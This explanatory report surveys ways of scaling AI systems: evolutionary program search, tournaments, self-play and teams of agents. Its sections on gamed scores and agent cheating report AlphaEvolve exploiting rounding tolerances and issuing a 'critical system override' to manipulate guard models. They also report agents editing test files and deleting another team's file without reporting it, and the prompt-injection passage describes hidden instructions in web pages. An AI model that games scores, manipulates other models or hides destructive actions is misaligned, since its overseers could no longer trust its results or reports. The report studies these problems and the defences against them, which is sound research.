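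Web pages can be wrong, and several pages that agree may all have copied the same error. Pages and files can also contain prompt injections, which are instructions that someone has hidden there for a model to follow. The harness adds the page to the same text that contains the user's request, so the model has to work out which instructions to follow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 resists such attacks better than its predecessor in coding, computer use and browsing.

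The most serious errors are the ones that can't be undone. Sampling and tree search rely on a failed attempt wasting only computation. This is true when the model writes a proof or runs a program in a sandbox, but a system that tries eight ways of sending an email may send eight emails. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without first asking the user.

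The harness can reduce this risk by checking actions before they happen. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0%, which fell to 4.3% with an automatic reviewer that can refuse actions. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 2.4% without the reviewer and 1.8% with it. Because the test uses tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, these rates don't predict how often the models fail in ordinary use.

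## Game-style scoring: automatic evaluators, tournaments and self-play

A short program can work out who won a game of Go, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games against itself without anyone judging them. Most writing can't be scored this way. Someone has to read a research plan to judge it, which is slow and expensive, and a second reader may disagree.

Other tasks can be made more like games. If a program can score an attempt, a system can make thousands of attempts and build on the best. Otherwise, a model can compare attempts in pairs and pick winners. A model can also play real games, or set itself problems that a computer can check.

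### Evolving programs

Suppose a mathematician wants to connect 50 points with as many links as possible, without creating any triangles or loops of four links. A computer can score a proposed network by counting its links and subtracting a penalty for each forbidden shape. A traditional search adds or removes one link at a time, and can get stuck at a network that no single change improves.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) use this example to explain evolutionary program search, in which a language model writes programs that build the network:

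1. Start a pool with a few simple programs.
2. Put some of the better programs into the model's prompt, along with any advice from the user.
3. Have the model write modified versions.
4. Run each new program and score what it produces.
5. Keep the best programs in the pool and return to step 2.

Searching among programs helps because many of the best mathematical objects, including the best network of 50 points, can be described in a short piece of code. The model's mistakes also do little harm, since a program built on a false idea usually scores badly and is dropped from the pool.

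Calling a model takes much longer than scoring a network, so a traditional search can try far more networks in the same time. Georgiev and colleagues addressed this by having the model write search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored by the best object it finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of candidates.

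They also asked for programs that work for every size of a problem, and scored them on a range of sizes. This worked on the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Huang and Yang's loop of criticism and revision had failed to solve. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. The researchers helped by scoring the search only on grids whose side is a perfect square, and it found the best arrangement for every such grid, including 2025 = 45². It couldn't prove that no better arrangement exists, which is the harder part of the problem.

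### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2023 with FunSearch. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. Its best-known result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496 points.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It evolves whole files with hundreds of lines of code, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36. It fell short on the other eight.

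One of AlphaEvolve's improvements was a set of 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had suspected that such a set existed, but had found only 110 points after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found the set in a few days, with advice about the likely symmetry of the answer. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have matched any one of the results in a few months, but that the team needed a day or two per problem and often had no expertise in the field.

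AlphaEvolve disproved no major conjecture, and it struggled with problems about prime numbers even with expert hints. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuited to problems that need a new insight.

AlphaEvolve's results also depended on the user. On one problem, it found only weak constructions until the researchers told it how good a known construction was. Its constructions then improved at once and eventually matched the known one. Experts in a problem's field always got better results than other users.

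A stronger model wasn't always worth the higher price. On one fairly simple problem, a model that cost 15 to 30 times less per token needed only about twice as many calls as the stronger one, and could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

People have since used AlphaEvolve outside pure mathematics. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve designed quantum processor circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of its open successors, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

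### Does evolution beat plain sampling?

AlphaEvolve's results don't show how much the evolution contributed, because a good evaluator also helps a system that writes thousands of unrelated programs and keeps the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four of them. A second simple baseline matched or beat it on six. This method samples in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

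The experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. But how people posed a problem clearly mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also mattered, since ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice, but in one of three without the advice.

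Many comparisons give each method the same number of programs, which favours evolutionary search because it uses more tokens per program. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for independent sampling. Evolutionary prompts are longer because they contain earlier programs.

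One study replayed 600 recorded runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, and gave independent sampling the same number of tokens. Evolution was at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. It was 23% to 28% better in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. These margins probably understate evolution's long-run advantage, since it was still improving at the largest budget the study could compare, while sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks.

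An earlier paper from the same group, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), reports that the ranking of evolutionary methods depends on the budget. On one task, the same method ranked worst with a single run and best with 40.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a case more favourable to evolution, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs to divide up a mobile network's capacity. Over runs of 64 programs, evolution kept finding better ones, while repeated prompting improved little after the first few. The runs were matched by number of programs, though, so evolution may have used more tokens.

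Evolution seems most useful when a good program can be improved repeatedly, as on the Heilbronn problem. When a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edited one, sampling produces more attempts for the same money.

### Training during the search

AlphaEvolve improves a pool of programs while leaving the model unchanged. TTT-Discover also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem, which goes beyond amplification because it changes the weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 rounds, each with 512 attempts by the open model gpt-oss-120b, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

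Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score, but a search for a record-breaking solution needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score and β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training subtracts the average from each score, which gives −1, 0 and +1, so it neither encourages nor discourages the middle attempt. With β = 2, dividing TTT-Discover's weights by their average and subtracting 1 gives about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training makes the two lower-scoring attempts less likely and the best one more likely.

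TTT-Discover uses a rule much like AlphaGo Zero's to choose which earlier solution to build on, but it scores each solution by the best result that has come from it rather than the average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model, and with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. Three of the tasks were to tighten bounds on mathematical constants. Another was to write a fast program for a graphics chip:

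| | Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | First autocorrelation bound (lower) | Second autocorrelation bound (higher) | Chip program, microseconds (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | |
| Best of 25,600 samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | 5,390 |
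| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 1,161 |

Plain sampling beat even AlphaEvolve on the first problem, but it was far behind the best human on the chip program. Success there depended on training during the search. The comparison puts OpenEvolve at a disadvantage, because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish an answer. Training didn't always produce a record. AlphaEvolve kept its lead on the second autocorrelation bound, and TTT-Discover was no better than the top human entry on another chip program.

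Training on programs from the evolving pool also seems to work better than training from a fixed starting program. *PACEvolve++* (2026) cites this finding from ThetaEvolve, a similar system from 2025.

### Tournaments of ideas

A model can compare two hypotheses about the cause of a disease and pick the more convincing one, even though no program can score either. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of agents that proposes research ideas, runs a tournament of such comparisons. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025). The model compares leading hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate over several turns, and compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn. The system prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses and matches that include new or highly rated ones.

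If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a match is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much ratings can change per match. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose a new hypothesis at 1,200 meets one at 1,400, and K is 32. Its expected score, E, is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points, and the ratings become about 1,224 and 1,376. If it loses, it drops only 7.7 points, because it was expected to lose.

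Each match moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the average rating stays at 1,200 even if every idea in the pool is bad. A hypothesis with a rating of 1,500 is one that the judge usually preferred to its rivals, but it could still be false.

Google's researchers tested the link between ratings and correctness on difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This shows that the ratings help identify correct answers when the judge knows the subject well enough to spot errors. It is weaker evidence about new hypotheses, where the judge may lack the relevant facts and may rate a familiar or well-argued idea above a correct one.

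Laboratory experiments also supported some of Co-Scientist's proposals, including drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. But experts had helped choose which proposals to test. To learn whether the rating itself predicts success, researchers would have to test low-rated proposals too.

### The consensus game

A model's answer can depend on whether it writes the answer itself or rates answers it is given. Asked for the capital of Australia, a weak model might write "Sydney" more often than "Canberra", yet rate "Canberra" as more likely to be correct when it sees both. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) try to reconcile these two ways of answering in *The Consensus Game*.

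One player, the generator, is secretly told to answer correctly or incorrectly, then picks an answer from a list. The other, the discriminator, sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players win if the guess is right. Both players' starting strategies come from the same model.

The players could win every time with a meaningless code, such as "Sydney" for correct and "Canberra" for incorrect. The game therefore penalises each player for moving far from the model's original probabilities. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the two strategies until they settle, then ranks the answers by how strongly the players agree that they are correct. In the example, "Canberra" can move ahead if the discriminator favours it more strongly than the generator favours "Sydney".

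The method needs no training. With it, LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, outperformed the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several benchmarks. Those models are old, and it is unclear how much today's reasoning models would gain, since they already check their own answers. Like voting, the game can't correct a mistake that both players share.

### Self-play

Go programs improved by playing against themselves, because their opponent got stronger as they did. Two projects from 2025 applied this to training language models.

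In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both writes problems and solves them. The problems are about short programs, and come in three kinds:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. The program's output serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to write one.

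The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for proposing good ones. The reward for proposing a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, but a problem it never solves earns zero. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves every time earns zero. This keeps the problems difficult but solvable as the model improves.

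Training used no mathematics problems, but a Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion weights gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, compared with about 5 on coding tests. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only about 3 on each.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model on real two-player games, including noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards). The model plays both sides and is rewarded for the winner's moves. Since one side may have an advantage from the start, the training compares each result with the average for that side. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the scores of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning. Training it instead on 25,000 games by expert players helped less.

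The SPIRAL researchers suggest that poker improved mathematics because both reward habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values. But the game may just have brought out skills that the model already had. Gideoni and colleagues mention a finding by Shao and colleagues (not the DeepSeek group) that some models improve even when their rewards are random. Qwen models are the best-known example, so gains on Qwen alone would be weak evidence for self-play. A later version of the SPIRAL paper reports gains of up to 10% across four models, including Llama models, which makes it less likely that random rewards would have produced the same gains.

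In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with several other methods, including their own system, SPICE, which uses self-play with problems drawn from a large collection of documents. Absolute Zero again improved small models, but SPICE improved them more, perhaps because a model that invents all its own problems can run out of new ones.

### When the score can be gamed

A search for high scores will also find ways to get them without doing the task. AlphaEvolve was very good at this, as Tao describes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The evaluator allowed a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the distances differed by less than that error.

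Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle they had invented. Three guards stand in front of three doors, one of which hides $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third does either depending on the question. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. Three cheap language models played the guards.

AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because its complicated questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulating the guards. The winning program announced a "critical system override" and told each guard to act "solely as a truth-teller". It earned the full $110 every time. The score depended only on the money earned, so manipulating the guards counted as solving the puzzle.

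Such exploits can also distort research on the methods. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, evolution's biggest apparent win was a transaction-scheduling program that scored five times as high as the best independent sample but had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, evolution's advantage fell to 2%. Evolution also copies successful exploits. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

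Selection makes even rare cheating a serious problem. If a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and cheating always gets the top score, the best of 100 attempts will be a cheat 63% of the time.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan measures cheating by agents in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

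| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so making agents capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat. The scenarios offer a chance to cheat, so the rates don't measure how often the models cheat across all their work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that such chances come up many times a day and that developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%".

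A low rate may also leave out cheating too subtle to detect. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models game their scores in more sophisticated ways.

### Making scores harder to game

The most direct remedy is a stricter evaluator. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, which would have exposed the polygon trick, and using the worst-case score wherever a measurement is uncertain. One of the 67 problems is to find the largest sofa that fits around a corner in a corridor. If the sofa's position were checked only at certain moments, a program could cheat by letting it pass through the wall in between. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa almost exactly.

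This takes work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Closing one loophole can also leave others. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden mathematical function by sending questions to a cheap model that had access to it, and it found questions that made the model output the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, but the model's answers were often wrong.

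Oved and colleagues recommend auditing the winning programs by rerunning them and checking that they did the whole task. This caught the scheduling program, but it wouldn't have caught a data-transfer planner that supplied its own false prices, because rerunning the planner produced the same false cost. The researchers found that exploit only by comparing the planner's data with the real network.

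A model can also judge the agent's work by reading it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the code. A model acting as judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases remain difficult. Selecting for the judge's approval may also favor work that fools the judge.

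Developers can also try to stop models from learning to cheat. The post *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an experiment that trained a large Claude model on many tasks with scores it could game. The model learned to game them, and its behaviour got worse in other ways. To prevent this, developers have to find the loopholes before training or catch the cheating during it. According to the post, the industry still has no general solution.

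## Teams of agents working on one task

An agent here is a model in a harness that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools. The members of a team are often copies of one model, each with its own context window. They choose what to report and what to read as they work, whereas in an evolutionary search a fixed program decides which earlier attempts the model sees.

Unlike agents making independent attempts, agents on a team can share findings, so they can build on each other's discoveries and avoid repeating each other's failures. They can also divide the work, as MAKER did with the Tower of Hanoi, so that the team can handle more material than fits in one context window.

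Agents that share nothing repeat one another's searches and reading, but sharing results takes computation. If each of 10 agents writes a 1,000-token report and all the others read it, the team reads 90,000 tokens; with 100 agents, it reads 9.9 million. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, add that useful results get lost among work of unknown quality, and that in a large group, at least one agent is likely to stall or crash at any time.

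Qi and colleagues built ScaleMAS, a system that limits how much each agent reads. Agents publish short messages to a shared store and search it as needed. A search returns a fixed number of messages, ranked by relevance and by how often later messages cite them. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, going from one agent to 16 raised accuracy on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus from 38.1% to 65.3%. At about 20 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 60%, while 16 agents that all read a single shared text scored 26%.

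### Debate

Research on teams of language models largely began with multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. In 2024, Smit and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably beat simpler prompting. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, adding agents to a debate used more tokens without improving accuracy.

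One likely reason is that models tend to go along with a majority. Once agents have read one another's answers, their votes are no longer independent, and agents that had avoided a common mistake can switch to it.

### One agent with the same budget

Developers often report higher scores for teams than for single agents. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. But a team normally uses more tokens, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed.

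Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens. The Stanford researchers used questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models. These are the average scores over all the models and both sets of questions:

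| Thinking tokens | One agent | Team working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

The single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget above 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Some of the teams' better results came from Gemini 2.5, where the budgets weren't equal in practice. A single call used far less than its thinking budget, while a team's several calls produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit.

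Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that one team member passes to the next. The messages are made from C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is simple. Anyone who has C can write the messages too, and then do whatever their recipient would have done. The best possible guess from C is therefore at least as good as the best possible guess from M.

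Real models don't make the best possible guess, because they overlook things in long or confusing texts. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams did better than single agents when the researchers heavily corrupted the input, and that weaker models gained more from teamwork. The theorem also assumes that all the information is already in C, whereas agents with tools can each bring in something new. It covers only information and leaves out the computation needed to use it. The statement of a maths problem determines the answer, for example, but someone still has to work it out. The Stanford result is therefore good evidence about short reasoning questions but weak evidence about long projects.

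Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Their rule of thumb is that teams help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt when it scores higher. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on simulated customer-service conversations. In their team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. When its tokens were limited, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, even where the rule predicted a gain. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. A better-designed team might have done better, because the planning agent never saw the tool descriptions.

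### Ten teams of ten

The best evidence for teams comes from long tasks that a program can score. Junlin Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12 such tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, including writing programs for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and designing a stiff structure from limited material. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, for 12 hours, or for six hours on a task about attacking a web browser.

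The researchers compared 100 agents each working alone, in ten teams of ten, and as a single team. In each case, the result was the best solution any agent found. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but they shared a forum where they could post notes and read each other's.

At 100 agents, the teams of ten beat the independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. With only ten agents, the advantage was 10%. Five of the tasks show how much the gain varied:

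| Task | Best of 100 agents | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a Lean project (% filled) | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Chip program, KDA (speed) | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Classifying points in a network (0–100) | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid (0–100) | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Chip program, Kimi-Linear (speed) | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

Teams gained most where single agents got stuck. They lost on Kimi-Linear, where almost every attempt failed and there was little to share.

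Wang and colleagues compared a single team of 100 agents with ten teams of ten on four tasks, and the ten small teams beat the large one on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the large team did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. The single team also scored lower on all four tasks with 100 agents than with 64. These comparisons rest on only one or two runs per task at each of those sizes.

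The small number of team runs also weakens the main comparison. There were only ten or eleven per task, so the result for ten teams is essentially the best run in the whole pool, and one lucky team could change it. Team members also used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents. That probably doesn't explain the large gains, because adding more independent agents had almost stopped helping. On every task, 50 independent agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did.

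### The mean and the spread

The formula for the expected best of N scores explains much of this result. A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of size k, so

expected best score ≈ μ_k + σ_k√(2 ln(B/k))

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of teams of size k. Independent agents (k = 1) provide the most draws, but each has a low mean. A single team of 100 provides one draw. Since ln 1 = 0, the second term disappears and the team scores only its mean. Small teams have a higher mean than single agents and still provide several draws.

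On the network task, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. With the exact gains for a bell curve, 2.51σ for 100 draws and 1.54σ for ten, the predictions are

- 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Taking a tenth as many draws lowers the score by only about one standard deviation, and teamwork raised the mean on this task by more than two standard deviations.

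The formula correctly predicted which side would win on nine of the 12 tasks and underestimated the teams on the other three. In the advertising task, some agents failed badly, which gave the independent agents a standard deviation of 17.9 around a mean of 62.0. The formula assumes a symmetric bell curve, so it predicted that the best of 100 agents would score about 107 on a scale that stops at 100. The real figure was 77.3. On the KDA chip program, single agents clustered just below a speed of 12. The formula doesn't allow for such a ceiling, so it predicted that teams would bring a 1% gain, but the measured gain was 40%.

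The formula also needs μ_k and σ_k as inputs, so people can't use it to choose a team size until they have run teams of different sizes. It doesn't explain why the mean fell in the largest teams.

### What members share

The forum posts suggest that copying explains this result. Copying spreads progress quickly, but it also draws the team towards one idea. Wang and colleagues think this helps a small team and makes a large one converge. Agents mostly posted what they had tried and its score, often with tags such as WIN or FAIL. They agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of its appearance. The forum's index may have added to the convergence, since it showed the largest teams only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts.

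Agents also tried to avoid duplicating work. In a task about finding the source of groundwater pollution, 86% of teams started announcing experiments before running them. This only partly worked. In the two runs that Wang and colleagues could trace in detail, a third of the announcements named settings that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

Some of a team's benefit comes just from extra attempts. On the network task, a team of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, while the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6. Sharing clearly mattered with ten agents, where a team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. Teams of ten also won this comparison on eight of the 12 tasks overall.

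When one agent acted as manager, assigning the work and handling all communication between the others, teams did worse than both forum teams and independent agents on three tasks at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager, and they learned of one another's findings only if the manager passed them on.

Teams also helped less when the model was stronger. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they were ahead of a single agent at every budget on three of eight tasks, level on three and slightly behind on two. A team adds little where a single agent already does well, roughly as Kim and colleagues' rule predicts.

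### Where helpers earn their cost

In other teams, a lead agent hands out parts of the work and assembles the results. At the AI company Cohere, Samway, D'souza and colleagues tested this design in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026). Their main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each, the agents can run a finished program and read its documentation but not its code, and they have to write a program that behaves the same way.

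With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, teams scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. They also took longer, at least 3.5 times as long per task when the lead waited for its workers. Teams were faster when the lead kept working in the meantime, but the lead sometimes finished before its workers had reported.

Samway and colleagues measured the value of helpers as

(team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

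Workers that helped only with planning added 3.8 points per extra $100, and no other arrangement added more than 2.4. Workers that helped with planning, writing and testing added 1.4. Planning help alone achieved the same score as help at every stage, at half the cost.

This makes sense for ProgramBench, where the hard part is discovering what the original program does. Several helpers can test different features at the same time, before anyone writes code. On Commit0, a smaller benchmark that supplies the outline of the code, helpers were more useful for writing code. So helpers are most useful at the stage that slows the task most.

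Cheaper models can also do the planning. Replacing the Sol workers with Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, kept 47.5% of the gain for 13.9% of the added cost. With 16 Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol working alone, because Sol had to build on their output. Beyond four workers, extra writers and testers didn't help. Letting agents message one another while working didn't help either, since the lead already received their reports.

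Samway and colleagues didn't give the single agent the same budget for repeated attempts as the team. Their results can guide spending within a team, but they don't show whether a team is the best way to spend the money.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The largest publicly described team is the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid can, according to the standard equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run went:

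1. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Different groups got different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.
3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result.
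4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used the coding program Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts for the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

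Several things besides the number of agents could explain the success. The model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. People chose where to concentrate effort and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI has not reported a comparison run of the same model with one agent, or with far fewer, which would be needed to find out what using many agents contributed.

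Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, mainly credited the power of the underlying model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI didn't know because such runs are so expensive. Brown knows the system well and has no obvious reason to play down his own field, but his figure is a judgement made without a comparison run.

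### More ability or only more speed?

A team of agents adds speed if it reaches a result sooner than a single agent would. It adds ability if a single agent wouldn't reach the result even with the same total computation as the team and as much time as it needed.

Much of the evidence suggests that adding agents helps by speeding up the work. Understanding AI reports that, in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

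In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights to work in organisations of up to nine agents. They compared an organisation with a single agent that used the same trained model and number of tokens. The single agent achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain by thinking for longer. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

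Even as a source of speed, teams are inefficient. Economists describe this with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In the usual form, N workers finish a task N^λ times as fast as one worker, so the work divides perfectly when λ = 1. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. A team of 100 would then be 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent but use 4 to 10 times as many total working hours.

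If the same range applied to 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, the team would have been about 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent, and one agent would have needed between one and six years to do what the team did in 88 hours. This is only an illustration, because Ord's estimate is for a different model and the calculation assumes that one agent would have succeeded at all.

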